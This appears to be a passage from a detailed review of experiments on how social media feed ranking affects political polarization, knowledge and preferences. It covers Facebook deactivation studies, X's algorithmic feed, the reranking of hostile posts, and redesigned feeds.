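The first large deactivation experiment took place before the 2018 US midterm elections. For *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues paid Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. More than 90% of the treatment group complied. Their well-being rose by 0.09 SD, their news knowledge fell by about 0.2 SD, and an index of political polarization fell by 0.16 SD (0.08 to 0.24).

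Much of the last result, which is often cited as proof that Facebook polarizes, comes from one question in the index. It covered how often participants had recently seen news that helped them understand each party's point of view. Leaving Facebook changes what news people see, but most researchers wouldn't call that change polarization. Without this question, the effect is about half as large and no longer significant. On narrower measures, disagreement over issues fell significantly, by 0.10 SD, while the 0.06 SD fall in affective polarization was not significant.

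A much larger test followed as part of the 2020 partnership. In *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024) recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent more than 15 minutes a day on the platform. They offered 27% of them $150 to stay off it for the six weeks before the election. The rest got $25 to stay off for only the first week, so that both groups experienced deactivating. The comparison therefore covers the remaining five weeks.

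During those weeks, about 90% of the control group used the platform on a given day, compared with 15 to 20% of the treatment group. Allcott and colleagues adjust for this incomplete compliance by, in effect, dividing the difference between the groups by the share of use that the payment eliminated. Their estimates therefore apply to people who stay away, and are somewhat larger than the intention-to-treat effects.

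| Outcome | Leaving Facebook | Leaving Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Affective polarization | −0.031 SD (−0.062 to 0.000) | −0.030 SD (−0.064 to 0.003) |
| Political knowledge | −0.033 SD (−0.069 to 0.003) | close to zero (−0.028 to 0.050) |
| Political participation | −0.167 SD (significant) | −0.090 SD (significant) |

Both estimates for affective polarization are in the direction critics of social media expect, but neither is significant after correction for testing several outcomes. They may not be trivial, though, since affective polarization in the US has grown by an average of 0.021 SD a year since 1978, and 0.031 SD is about a year and a half of growth at that rate. For disagreement over issues, the intervals rule out effects larger than 0.04 SD in either direction, in contrast to the 2018 result. Allcott and colleagues suggest the results may differ because other sources are also full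 of politics during a presidential campaign, or because the two studies asked about different issues.

The small overall effect on knowledge combines two effects that partly cancel out. Without Facebook, people were worse at recognizing real news events, by 0.098 SD. They may also have become slightly better at telling true stories from misinformation (0.042 SD, not significant after correction), and fewer believed, for example, that millions of people had cast fraudulent ballots. The fall in participation came mostly from posting about politics and signing petitions online, and some of that fall is almost automatic because people can't post on a platform they have left.

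The most striking estimate is that leaving Facebook lowered net votes for Trump by the equivalent of 1.3% of Trump voters switching to Biden. This narrowly missed the researchers' preset threshold for significance. There is some reason to doubt it, because people's opinion of Trump hardly changed, and that change would predict an effect on votes less than a third as large.

Results from other countries are mixed. *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being* (Arceneaux, Foucault and colleagues, 2024) repeated the experiment with 2,246 people during the 2022 French presidential election. Those who deactivated were slightly happier and knew less about the news, and there was no overall effect on polarization. The study was less sensitive than the American one, with an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.14 SD. It is also uncertain how well participants complied. The polling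 firm checked that accounts were inactive, but well under half of the treatment group said they had not looked at their feeds at all.

An earlier experiment with 556 people in Bosnia and Herzegovina found that leaving Facebook during the week of the Srebrenica genocide commemoration made people *more* hostile to other ethnic groups. Arceneaux and colleagues report the researchers' guess that people who stayed on Facebook saw members of other groups expressing contrition, while those who left talked mostly with people from their own group. If that is right, the effect of leaving a platform depends as much on what people do instead as on what they stop seeing. In the 2020 study, other social media and news apps took up the equivalent of about a quarter of the time people had been spending on Facebook.

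This makes it harder to infer the effects of ranking from deactivation experiments. A null result could mean that ranking does little, or that its harm and the platform's benefits roughly cancel out. The first explanation seems more likely for the US, because the ranking experiments also suggest that ranking does little, and they removed much less of what might be beneficial.

### Random posts instead of ranked ones

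A chronological feed still reflects the user's choices, because it shows posts from accounts they follow. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (Kalra, 2025) describes an experiment that removed those choices as well. It ran on an Indian platform similar to TikTok, with about 200 million users, which Kalra calls "TipTop" to protect its identity. The platform replaced the personalized feed with randomly chosen posts for 2 million users and left it unchanged for 6 million others. The experiment had two advantages over the Meta studies, because it did not rely on volunteers (users had consented through the terms of service) and did not take place during an election period.

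Kalra focused on "toxic" posts, meaning political posts that an automated classifier rated as abusive. Most were aimed at India's Muslim minority. Over a month, the number of toxic posts that treated users viewed fell by 27%, from an average of 19, and the number they shared fell by 20%. But when they did see a toxic post, they were 18% more likely to share it.

A random feed gives everyone roughly the platform's average mix of posts, so the effect depended on what each user had been getting before. Among those who had seen the most toxic content, control users viewed 38 toxic posts in the month and treated users viewed 49% fewer. Among those who had seen the least, views of toxic posts rose from 10 to 13, but sharing did not rise, at least within the month. The model in the previous section's click example assumed the opposite, that each exposure makes the next click more likely.

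After the change, time spent on the platform fell by 35% and the number of posts viewed by 14%. Users with the most toxic feeds cut back the most, and in a survey they reported spending more time on other platforms, so some of the toxic viewing may have moved there. Political attitudes did not differ between the groups in the survey, which covered more than 8,000 people and could rule out changes of about 5 percentage points. That is 0.1 SD for a yes-or-no question that splits people evenly, so the test was less sensitive than the ones on Facebook.

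Kalra takes these results to mean that users' tastes are largely fixed and drive most of what they do online. The experiment supports the claim that tastes outlast a month of different content, but it is less informative about where those tastes came from. A user who had acquired a taste for hateful posts from years of personalized recommendations would behave like one who had always had it. Both would watch less, share more of what they found and look for the rest elsewhere. Kalra's formal model can't distinguish the two cases either, because it assumes preferences are fixed from the start.

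### Did Meta's emergency measures spoil the comparison?

The control condition in the chronological-feed study, Facebook's ranked feed, changed during the experiment. Around the 2020 election, Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to the ranked feed to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud. Guess and colleagues did not report these changes in their paper.

In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (2024), Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues used a separate Meta dataset on views of news links. They found that untrustworthy outlets' share of news views fell by about 24% after the election and stayed low until early March 2021. Guess and colleagues had reported that the ranked feed contained 40.9% less untrustworthy content than the chronological one. Bagchi and colleagues argue that a considerable part of that difference may come from the emergency measures,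 and that readers could wrongly conclude that Facebook's usual algorithm protects people from misinformation.

The study found about 59 untrustworthy posts in the ranked feed for every 100 in the chronological feed. If the measures caused the whole 24% drop, affected only the ranked feed and applied throughout the study, the ranked feed would have had roughly 78 without them (59 ÷ 0.76). That is about 22% fewer than the chronological feed, instead of 41% fewer.

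Any of those assumptions could be wrong. The experiment began almost six weeks before the drop, which would make the bias smaller. But Bagchi and colleagues note that the election may have brought a surge of misinformation, in which case the measures' effect was larger than 24%. The two datasets also define untrustworthy content differently.

*We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* (Jackson, 2024) describes 12 of the 63 changes, which appear in a leaked memo that Jackson helped write for the congressional investigation of the January 6th attack on the US Capitol. One measure demoted posts in proportion to the system's confidence that they contained hate speech or incitement. Another demoted posts with keywords about voter fraud, and others demoted publishers with low quality scores. Meta withdrew the voter-fraud measure on 30 November and several others in December, then brought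 many of them back after the attack. So the ranked feed that served as the control probably changed more than once before the experiment ended on 23 December.

The researchers stand by their methods and results. According to Jackson, they also say they had warned that their findings were more nuanced than Meta suggested. The original paper says that results might differ under another ranking system. Meta has cited the partnership's studies as evidence that its platforms have less influence on politics than many people assume. *Science*, which had published the paper, printed the criticism along with an editorial. The editorial said that the emergency efforts may have swayed the paper's conclusions, according to Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*.

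The criticism is strongest on exposure to misinformation, which Bagchi and colleagues measured. Its implications for attitudes are less clear. If the measures made the ranked feed unusually calm, the experiment compared a chronological feed with a milder version of the usual algorithm, and switching off the usual one might have had a larger effect. The reshares and like-minded experiments ran over the same months, so they may have the same problem. But the criticism can't explain every null result. The 2020 deactivation period ended the day after the election, before any measures that Meta introduced in the following weeks, and Kalra's experiment did not involve Meta.

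The episode also bears on whether recommender systems can be corrected. Meta could apparently reduce the amount of untrustworthy news in the feed within weeks, and could also reverse the change without telling users or the researchers studying them. The public still doesn't know exactly what most of the 63 changes did or when they were in force.

### What the null results rule out

The removal experiments show that ranking affects how long people stay, how much political news they get and how much abuse they see. The estimated effect on affective polarization is below 0.03 SD, with an interval of ±0.03 SD, so a true effect above 0.06 SD (1.5 points if the standard deviation is 25) is unlikely. This is strong evidence against the idea that ranking keeps Americans much more hostile to the other party than they would be within weeks of switching it off.

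Smaller effects remain possible, and better feeds may produce effects of about this size. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested several redesigned feeds over six months and found that affective polarization fell by an average of 0.03 SD.

The experiments also can't measure the effects the ranking had before it was switched off. If someone who has taken French lessons for ten years cancels them for three months, a test at the end would show no effect of cancelling, even though the lessons had taught them French. Nyhan and colleagues say their own study can't capture the effects of earlier Facebook use or effects that build up over years. The X experiment by Gauthier and co-workers gives a reason to take this limitation seriously, because switching the algorithm on and switching it off had different effects.

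There is some evidence against the idea that the feed has most of its effect in a user's first few years. If it did, newer users might have responded more to a change. But when Nyhan and colleagues reduced the like-minded content in people's Facebook feeds, they found no sign that the effect depended on age or on how long ago people had joined. This is only a weak check, since the study did not test a first encounter with the ranked feed.

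The participants in these experiments were also unrepresentative of users in general. Only 1.3% of the 14.6 million Facebook users who saw the invitation to the reshares study consented to take part, according to Iyer. All participants in the Meta studies were adults, and those in the ranking experiments used Facebook more than average. Their friends' feeds did not change, so the experiments could not show what would happen if everyone's feed changed at once.

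The null results rule out a large effect from removing the ranking for weeks or months in adults, most of whom had already used it for years. Even if feeds had pushed users toward extremes during those earlier years, as Russell claims, the experiments could have produced the same results.

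## What happens when an algorithm is switched on or redesigned?

The Meta experiments and Kalra's in India took a ranked feed away from people who were used to one. Other experiments have switched ranking on for people who didn't have it, or kept the ranking but changed which posts it favours. Both kinds of change have shifted political attitudes slightly.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

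In 2023, X users could choose between a chronological feed, "Following", and an algorithmic feed, "For you", which added posts from accounts they didn't follow and moved or hid posts from accounts they did. This choice allowed Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues to run an experiment without X's cooperation, which they report in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026). They used the polling company YouGov to recruit Americans who used X at least several times a month. About 76% were already using the algorithmic feed, which was the default, and 24% were using the chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned everyone to one of the two feeds and paid them a few dollars to stay on it. After an average of seven weeks, 4,965 people completed the final survey.

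Because people started on different feeds, the study was in effect two experiments. Some of the 1,206 people who started on the chronological feed were assigned to switch the algorithm on, and some of the 3,759 who started on the algorithmic feed were assigned to switch it off. The rest of each group were assigned to stay on the feed they had. About 85% of people said they kept to their assignment always or most of the time, and among those whose settings the researchers could check, 89% were on the feed they were assigned.

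| Share of participants who | Stayed on chronological | Switched algorithm on | Stayed on algorithmic | Switched algorithm off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Called the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Lacked a positive view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Followed a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

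People who switched the algorithm on also gave higher priority to issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime. On an index of all the questions about policy and current news, they moved 0.12 SD in a conservative direction (95% interval 0.04 to 0.21), enough to move someone from the 50th percentile of opinion to about the 55th. They also used X more, by 0.14 SD on an index of engagement.

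Switching the algorithm off did not reverse any of this. The index moved only 0.02 SD, in the conservative direction. The reported p-value implies an interval of about −0.03 to 0.06, so this experiment was precise enough to detect a fall of 0.12 SD. The asymmetry is also unlikely to be due to chance. If the two effects were equal and opposite, they would add up to zero, but they add up to 0.14 SD, with an interval of roughly 0.05 to 0.24.

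Neither switch affected how people felt about the parties. An index of partisanship and affective polarization changed by less than 0.01 SD in both experiments, although participants' opinions about that summer's news did shift. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that party loyalties are too rigid to change in a few weeks, which is partly why they included questions about current events.

By the working test, this is good evidence of influence. The researchers used X's own feeds, unmodified, and changed only which one people saw. But the study covers active users of one platform during one summer, more than six months after Elon Musk bought the company and about a year before he endorsed Trump. The direction of the effect may depend on the platform's owner, although earlier research found that Twitter's algorithm favoured right-wing content well before Musk took over.

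### Why opinions might not move back

The researchers offered participants a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each feed. The political balance differed only slightly. On average, about 17% of posts in the algorithmic feed were conservative and 33% were liberal, compared with 15% and 32% in the chronological feed. The types of accounts that wrote the posts differed more. News organizations wrote 11% of posts in the algorithmic feed and 27% in the chronological one. The corresponding shares were 27% and 22% for political activists, and 52% and 42% for entertainment accounts.

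These averages don't fully explain why opinions became more conservative. The algorithm changed the political balance most for Democrats, raising the conservative share of their political posts from 5.4% to 9.3%. For Republicans and independents, the share rose only from 52.4% to 54.2%. Yet the change in opinion seems to have come mainly from Republicans and independents, though the sample is too small to be sure. They may be more receptive to conservative posts, or seeing activists from their own side in place of news reports may have mattered more than the total amount of conservative content.

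Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people follow. The algorithm shows a user posts from accounts they don't follow, and the user starts following some of those accounts. Their posts still appear if the user later returns to the chronological feed, so switching the algorithm off doesn't undo the effects of its earlier suggestions.

Among participants who let the researchers see which accounts they followed, those who switched the algorithm on were 3.7 percentage points more likely to follow a conservative account (0.5 to 7.0), especially conservative activists. They were no more likely to follow liberal accounts or news outlets. At the end of the experiment, the share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher (2.6 to 15.5) in these participants' *chronological* feeds than in those of people who had never switched. Participants who returned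 to the "Following" tab would therefore have seen a more conservative feed than before they switched.

Only 556 of the people who started on the chronological feed shared their account names, so a difference of 3.7 points amounts to about ten people. New follows are unlikely to explain the whole change in opinion during the seven weeks, because the share of people who called the Trump investigations unacceptable rose by 5.5 points, more than the share following a conservative account did. Posts that the algorithm showed people directly presumably caused some of the change.

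A more basic limit is that users were switched at random but had chosen their original feeds themselves, so comparing the effects of switching the algorithm on and off means comparing different groups of people. Those who had picked the chronological feed were slightly older, better educated and more likely to use X for news. The asymmetry between the two effects remained when the researchers reweighted the groups to match on characteristics like these, but reweighting can't adjust for traits that nobody measured. For example, someone who wants control over what they read may both choose the chronological feed and react more strongly when they lose it.

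The second limit is that no participant went from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one and back. The claim that the algorithm's effects persist therefore combines results from two different groups of people. A direct test would switch a group of chronological-feed users to the algorithmic feed, then return a random half of them to their old feed. If the explanation is right, that half would keep their new opinions.

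It's also uncertain whether the people who switched the algorithm on were new to it. It was the default, so many of them had probably tried it and stopped using it. If that early exposure had permanently changed their opinions, a second exposure should have had less effect. The effect may therefore fade over a year or two of using the chronological feed, or the algorithm may have changed since they last used it.

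Gauthier and colleagues think their mechanism helps explain why switching off ranking on Facebook and Instagram had no measurable effect on attitudes. They add that people who deactivate their accounts do lose the accounts they follow, which could explain why those experiments found political effects. The second argument is fairly weak because the evidence for those effects is shaky. The first is plausible, but Facebook's feed was also less political than X's. About half of the posts in both X feeds were political, compared with roughly 14% of Facebook's ranked feed in 2020, so even a first encounter with Facebook's algorithm might have less effect on politics.

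If the mechanism is real, it also makes the algorithm's influence harder to correct. X users could leave the algorithm with one tap, and the option was free and visible, but leaving would not have removed the accounts it had led them to follow. They could still unfollow those accounts, but they would first have to realize that the algorithm had partly shaped their follow list, which looks like a record of their own choices.

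### Moving hostile posts up or down

The X experiment compared two feeds that differ in many ways at once. Other researchers have kept the platform's ranking and changed the position of one kind of post. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues did this with politically hostile posts on X during the 2024 presidential campaign, and reported it in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), which *Science* published in 2025.

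Their browser extension intercepted each participant's "For you" feed before it appeared on the screen. A language model then checked every political post for eight features, including hostility toward the other party, support for partisan violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. A post with at least four of the eight counted as hostile. Such posts made up about 11% of what participants normally saw. After three days with no changes, the extension altered the feeds for seven days in two parallel experiments, each with its own control group:

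- In one, with 727 people, it moved hostile posts far down the feed, so that participants saw 91% fewer of them than the control group. Nothing disappeared from the feed altogether. Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern University that the team wanted to avoid concerns about censorship.
- In the other, with 529 people, it inserted extra hostile posts that matched the participant's own politics, which raised exposure by 23%.

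The day after the experiment, participants rated how warmly they felt toward the other party from 0 to 100. Those who had seen less hostility felt 2.1 points warmer than their control group (0.2 to 4.1), and those who had seen more felt 2.5 points colder than theirs (0.2 to 4.8). Democrats and Republicans responded similarly. In short surveys inside the feed, people who saw less hostility also reported less anger and sadness, and those who saw more reported more, by 4 to 5 points on a 100-point scale. By the final survey, there was no significant effect on emotions.

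Both intervals come close to zero, so either result alone would be weak evidence. Together they are stronger, because the two experiments moved warmth in opposite directions, as the researchers had predicted. Participants are also unlikely to have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted, because 74% said the extension did not affect their experience of X.

The two effects were about the same size, although the first experiment changed the feed much more than the second. The average participant saw 158 posts a day, about 17 of them hostile, so the first experiment removed roughly 15 hostile posts a day and the second added about 4. Adding a few hostile posts may do more harm than removing many does good, but the intervals are so wide that the difference could easily be due to chance.

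An expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain thinks the result can reconcile the earlier experiments, because seeing more or less animosity has a measurable effect on people even though changing how much they hear from each side often does little. This explanation fits the Facebook results reasonably well, since Nyhan and colleagues moved down posts from like-minded sources regardless of content, including holiday photos as well as political abuse. The same expert warns against generalizing from the size of the effect, because participants had very political feeds and the campaign was at its most heated.

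The Prosocial Ranking Challenge, Stray and colleagues' test of redesigned feeds, also used a browser extension, but it covered Facebook, Reddit and X together and ran longer, for six months from September 2024 to February 2025. The researchers held a competition for new ranking algorithms, picked three entries and added two of their own. They then randomly assigned 9,386 people to one of these five algorithms or to the platforms' usual ranking.

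| Redesign | What it did | Change in affective polarization (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments with qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | −0.015 SD (−0.052 to 0.022) |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved down insults, threats and moral outrage | −0.042 SD (−0.075 to −0.009) |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced the most political fifth of posts with surprising ones, such as a prominent conservative backing a Democrat | −0.020 SD (−0.057 to 0.017) |
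| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both Republicans and Democrats to value | −0.011 SD (−0.046 to 0.024) |
| Add News | Inserted posts from 95 reliable outlets across the political spectrum, up to 15% of the feed | −0.044 SD (−0.077 to −0.011) |
| All five together | | −0.027 SD (−0.051 to −0.003) |

On average, participants felt about 40 points warmer toward their own party than toward the other. The redesigns narrowed this gap by 1.5 points, though the interval for the change, roughly −3.0 to 0.1, just includes zero. Participants seemed to warm toward the other party and cool toward their own, but neither change was significant by itself.

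Polarization fell in all five groups, but these results are not independent, because every group was compared with the same control group. If that control group happened to be unusually polarized, all five redesigns would appear to reduce polarization. Stray and colleagues also registered ten primary outcomes in advance, and the combined result would not be statistically significant after a strict correction for that many tests. The main reason to believe it is that it agrees with earlier experiments, although the sizes of the effects are not directly comparable. Piccardi and colleagues found a change of 2.1 points in warmth toward the other party alone, whereas the change of 1.5 is in the gap between warmth toward one's own party and warmth toward the other.

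The redesigns had no detectable effect on most other outcomes, including well-being, empathy with the other party, support for partisan violence and knowledge of the news, even among people whose feeds contained extra news. General trust in other people rose slightly. Participants reported somewhat worse experiences on the platforms (by 0.038 SD), mostly in the groups that got added news or posts challenging stereotypes, possibly because both redesigns inserted posts from accounts that people didn't follow. Time on Facebook fell by about 20 seconds a day, while time on X rose by about as much.

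The experiment may understate the effect a redesign could have, because it altered only a small part of what people saw. The extension worked only on computers, where participants spent about ten minutes a day or less on the three platforms combined. Many also used them on their phones, with the ordinary ranking. The researchers also measured attitudes after less than the full six months, since some redesigns began as late as October and the last survey, which 3,739 people answered, was in January.

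Both teams rewrote feeds without the platforms' permission, and neither found that people stopped using them as a result. This is modestly encouraging for correctability because it shows that outsiders can build a working alternative to a platform's ranking. But these extensions can't change the feeds in phone apps, where most people use social media. The company would still have to change those itself, either by choice or because a law requires it.

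### Hearing more from the other side

Feeds might also polarize people by supplying mostly one side's news. *Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization* (Levy, 2020) reports a 2018 experiment that tested this idea without changing Facebook's ranking. At the end of a survey, participants were randomly offered one-click subscriptions to four liberal outlets, such as MSNBC, four conservative outlets, such as Fox News, or no outlets (the control group). About half of those offered subscriptions accepted at least one. Facebook's algorithm then selected which of the outlets' posts they saw, as it would for any subscriber.

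About 17,600 people answered a second survey two months later. Those whose offer came from the other side of politics were 0.03 SD less polarized on an index than those whose offer matched their own views, and the gap in their warmth toward the parties was 0.6 points smaller. These are intention-to-treat effects; for people who would subscribe when asked, Levy estimates 0.06 SD and about 1 point. Opinions on political issues and politicians did not detectably change. This is roughly the reverse of the X experiment, where opinions changed but feelings about the parties did not.

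The effect is small, but the change to the feed was also small. In the two weeks after the offer, people offered outlets from the other side saw 31 extra posts from those outlets, out of more than 2,300 posts in total. People offered like-minded outlets saw 64 extra posts. The gap arose partly because Facebook's algorithm was less likely to show posts from outlets on the other side, even to people who had subscribed to them. Levy infers that the algorithm may be increasing polarization. The inference is reasonable, but the experiment did not change the algorithm, so it can't show how much polarization the filtering causes.

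In the like-minded experiment on Facebook, a much larger shift in the balance of sources had no significant effect on polarization. But the interval around that result extends to about 0.03 SD, the size of the effect that Levy found. The two results are compatible if hearing from the other side reduces polarization very slightly, but not if the effect is strong.

*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes filter bubbles from rabbit holes, which people often confuse. In a filter bubble, the system keeps recommending videos that share the viewer's existing slant, while in a rabbit hole the recommendations also become more extreme over time. The researchers ran four experiments, with 8,883 participants in total, on a website they built to look like YouTube.

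Three of the experiments tested the filter bubble. Participants started with a video about gun control or the minimum wage, then chose each following video from four recommendations, up to a total of five videos. For some, three of the four recommendations took the same side as the video they had just watched. For others, the recommendations were evenly split. The researchers took the videos and the links between them from YouTube's real recommendations, but made the slanted version more one-sided than YouTube's own system. The fourth experiment tested the rabbit hole by assigning people a sequence of videos that were either equally extreme or increasingly extreme.

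The slanted recommendations changed which videos people chose and how long they stayed, but had no detectable effect on policy opinions, hostility between the parties or trust in the media. The videos themselves could apparently persuade, because the choice of the first video affected the opinions of political moderates. Over a single session, then, the recommendations influenced opinions less than the content did.

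Participants watched for an average of 23 minutes, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*. The result is good evidence that an evening of slanted recommendations doesn't noticeably radicalize ordinary viewers. But it provides almost no evidence about years of daily use, or about a small group of unusually susceptible people, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge.

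One study used automated accounts that first imitated the viewing histories of real users who watched extreme videos, then switched to moderate ones. YouTube's recommendations soon became moderate too. So viewers can quickly correct at least one system's recommendations by changing what they watch, although a study of automated accounts can't show whether real viewers would want to.

### How large are the effects?

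The table brings together the main results. Several of the intervals follow from p-values or standard errors in the papers.

| Change | Outcome | Time before measurement | Effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X's algorithm switched on | Policy and news attitudes, conservative direction | 7 weeks | 0.12 SD | 0.04 to 0.21 |
| X's algorithm switched off | Same | 7 weeks | 0.02 SD | −0.03 to 0.06 |
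| X's algorithm switched on | Partisanship and affective polarization | 7 weeks | 0.00 SD | −0.04 to 0.03 |
| Fewer hostile posts on X | Warmth toward the other party | 1 week | 2.1 points | 0.2 to 4.1 |
| More hostile posts on X | Same | 1 week | −2.5 points | −4.8 to −0.2 |
| Five redesigned feeds on three platforms | Affective polarization | Up to 4 months | −0.027 SD | −0.051 to −0.003 |
| Same | Gap in party warmth | Up to 4 months | −1.5 points | −3.0 to 0.1 |
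| Offer of news from the other side instead of one's own on Facebook | Affective polarization | 2 months | −0.03 SD | – |
| Same | Gap in party warmth | 2 months | −0.6 points | – |
| Slanted instead of balanced video recommendations | Policy attitudes and affective polarization | About 23 minutes | None detectable | – |

Four separate teams found that changing what a feed shows can change political attitudes, and random assignment rules out the usual alternative explanations. Several of the findings are fragile, with intervals that reach almost to zero. But reducing hostility, increasing it, adding news from the other side and redesigning the feed in several ways all moved feelings in the expected direction, which would be a strange coincidence if feeds had no influence. Some publication bias is possible, since positive results are easier to publish, but the large null results on Facebook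 appeared in equally prominent journals.

People who describe the effects as large often convert them into years. Affective polarization in the US has risen by about 0.6 points a year, so Stray and colleagues describe their 1.5-point reduction as reversing about two and a half years of growth. Piccardi and colleagues put their effects at three years or slightly more. These conversions are correct, but they make the effects sound larger than they are because polarization grows so slowly. A 1.5-point reduction would narrow a 40-point gap to 38.5. In a review that Stray and colleagues cite, other attempts to reduce polarization narrowed the gap by an average of 5.4 points, although most were one-off exercises whose effects may not last.

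The largest standardized effect on attitudes, the 0.12 SD from switching on X's algorithm, is also modest for any one person. If all the changes were in one direction, about 94 or 95 of every 100 people would have given the same answer to the question about the Trump investigations on either feed. The true effect could be a third as large as the estimate or nearly twice as large. The effect was on opinions about news events, which change more easily than party loyalty.

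A larger change to the feed also doesn't necessarily have a larger effect. Switching Facebook users to a chronological feed rearranged almost everything they saw but barely changed their attitudes. On X, about four extra hostile posts a day seem to have made people colder toward the other party within a week. A large rearrangement can include changes that cancel out, as may have happened on Facebook. An average effect near zero for one algorithm is therefore weak evidence about what another could do, especially one designed to change opinions.

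## Do feeds lead people away from what they would choose on reflection?

The experiments on ranking show that feeds can change people's opinions a little. But a survey of opinions can't show whether people would endorse the change if they thought it over. The evidence on whether feeds lead people away from what they would choose on reflection comes from studies that compare what people react to with what they say they want, and from studies of what people do when they can restrict their own use or leave a platform together.

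### Revealed and stated preferences

*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) defines revealed preferences as what people's behaviour suggests they want, and stated preferences as what they say they want. Engagement-based ranking relies on revealed preferences, because it treats a click or a reply as a sign that the user would like more of the same. Nobody can directly observe a third kind of preference, what someone would choose after careful thought, so researchers usually use stated preferences as a stand-in.

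Economists have traditionally trusted what people do more than what they say they want. Survey answers often predict behaviour badly, and people may give whichever answer sounds best. If someone says they want more foreign news but skips every article about it, they may not want it very much. But people often act quickly and without thinking. A guest who empties the bowl of crisps in front of them might have preferred the host to leave it in the kitchen.

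In experiments described in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, some people got recommendations based on what they actually wanted and others got ones based on what they ideally wanted. People were more likely to choose the first kind, and enjoyed them more. But those who got the second kind felt their time had been better spent, and were more willing to pay for the service and to use it again.

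Stated preferences can also be too high-minded. Kim and colleagues interviewed 20 Americans aged 19 to 24 who said they wanted reliable news but engaged with posts from unreliable sources. When asked to design a news feed for an imaginary person, they produced one they considered better and more satisfying than a feed built to maximize engagement. But people may choose worthier reading for someone else than for themselves. The study also can't show how common this gap between stated preferences and behavior is, because the researchers left out people who didn't have it.

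When people say they want one thing and click on another, that is some evidence that feeds lead them away from what they would choose on reflection, but it doesn't show whether their statements or their clicks are closer to their interests. The evidence is stronger when people also act on what they say, for example by giving something up to limit their own use of a feed.

### Posts that people react to but don't want

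In February 2023, Milli, Carroll and colleagues collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each of 806 American users, along with the ten newest from accounts that user followed. They mixed the tweets together and asked the user questions about each one, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it. The results appeared in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025).

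Users rated the algorithm's tweets slightly higher than the chronological ones, by 0.06 SD, but for political tweets they rated the algorithm's choices 0.18 SD lower. The tweets the algorithm chose were also more partisan and more hostile to the other side (both by 0.24 SD), and the political ones expressed much more anger (0.75 SD). After reading the algorithm's political tweets, users said they felt 0.17 SD worse about the other side.

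This is fairly good evidence that the algorithm served people's stated preferences badly on politics, but not that ranked feeds are full of things nobody wants. In Twitter's own tests, people spent more time on the ranked feed, and the users in this study also slightly preferred its tweets overall.

The chronological feed is also an imperfect baseline. Milli and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm influences whom people follow, as the X experiment later suggested. Comparing the two feeds would therefore miss any divergence the algorithm had already caused by changing whom a user follows.

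A later study, *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), compared X's feed with users' general values instead of their ratings of single posts. The researchers recruited 715 American users in September and October 2024. Participants completed a questionnaire about 19 basic values, such as caring, tradition, achievement and pleasure. A language model then scored how strongly each post in their feeds expressed each value.

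The researchers looked only at posts from accounts that people followed, and estimated which values made a post more likely to appear in the "For you" feed. They then ranked the values by how strongly the feed promoted them, and compared this ranking with each person's ranking of their own values. A rank correlation of 1 means that the two rankings are identical, 0 that they are unrelated, and −1 that one is the reverse of the other.

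| Compared with the user's own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| All posts from followed accounts | about 0.30 | about 0.30 |
| Posts that X's algorithm promoted | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Posts the user liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Posts the user reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts the user replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

People on X followed accounts that broadly shared their values, but the algorithm tended to promote the posts that didn't. Across all users, the correlation between their own values and the values X promoted was −0.15 (95% interval −0.17 to −0.13). X promoted posts about tradition, security and obeying rules, and demoted posts about caring for others and protecting nature. In a second sample, the correlation was again negative for Democrats (−0.20) but slightly positive for Republicans (0.04), so the mismatch may not apply to everyone.

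Epstein and colleagues think replies may explain the mismatch. People mostly like and repost what they agree with, but they also reply to argue. Replies made up only 6.8% of the reactions in the study, but X's code weights a reply ten times as heavily as a like. A post with a 5% chance of an angry reply therefore outranks one with a 45% chance of a like. If the user does reply, the system becomes more likely to predict replies to similar posts, and shows more of them.

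The explanation is plausible, but the study didn't test it. Epstein and colleagues had value scores for only 961 reactions, by 149 people. If 6.8% of those were replies, the figures for replies come from about 65 replies, spread across both parties. Epstein told Matthew Gault that the difference between the parties might instead exist because X has more right-wing content overall (Gault 2026, *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds*). The main analysis also appears to estimate a single set of promoted values for all users. If so, the correlations show how well the values X promotes on average suit each person, and showing that a loop learns from each user's own replies would take different evidence.

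*Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), Stanford HAI's announcement of the study, overstates the result by saying that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. The paper found that they are less likely to like or repost such content, and likes and reposts are far more common than replies.

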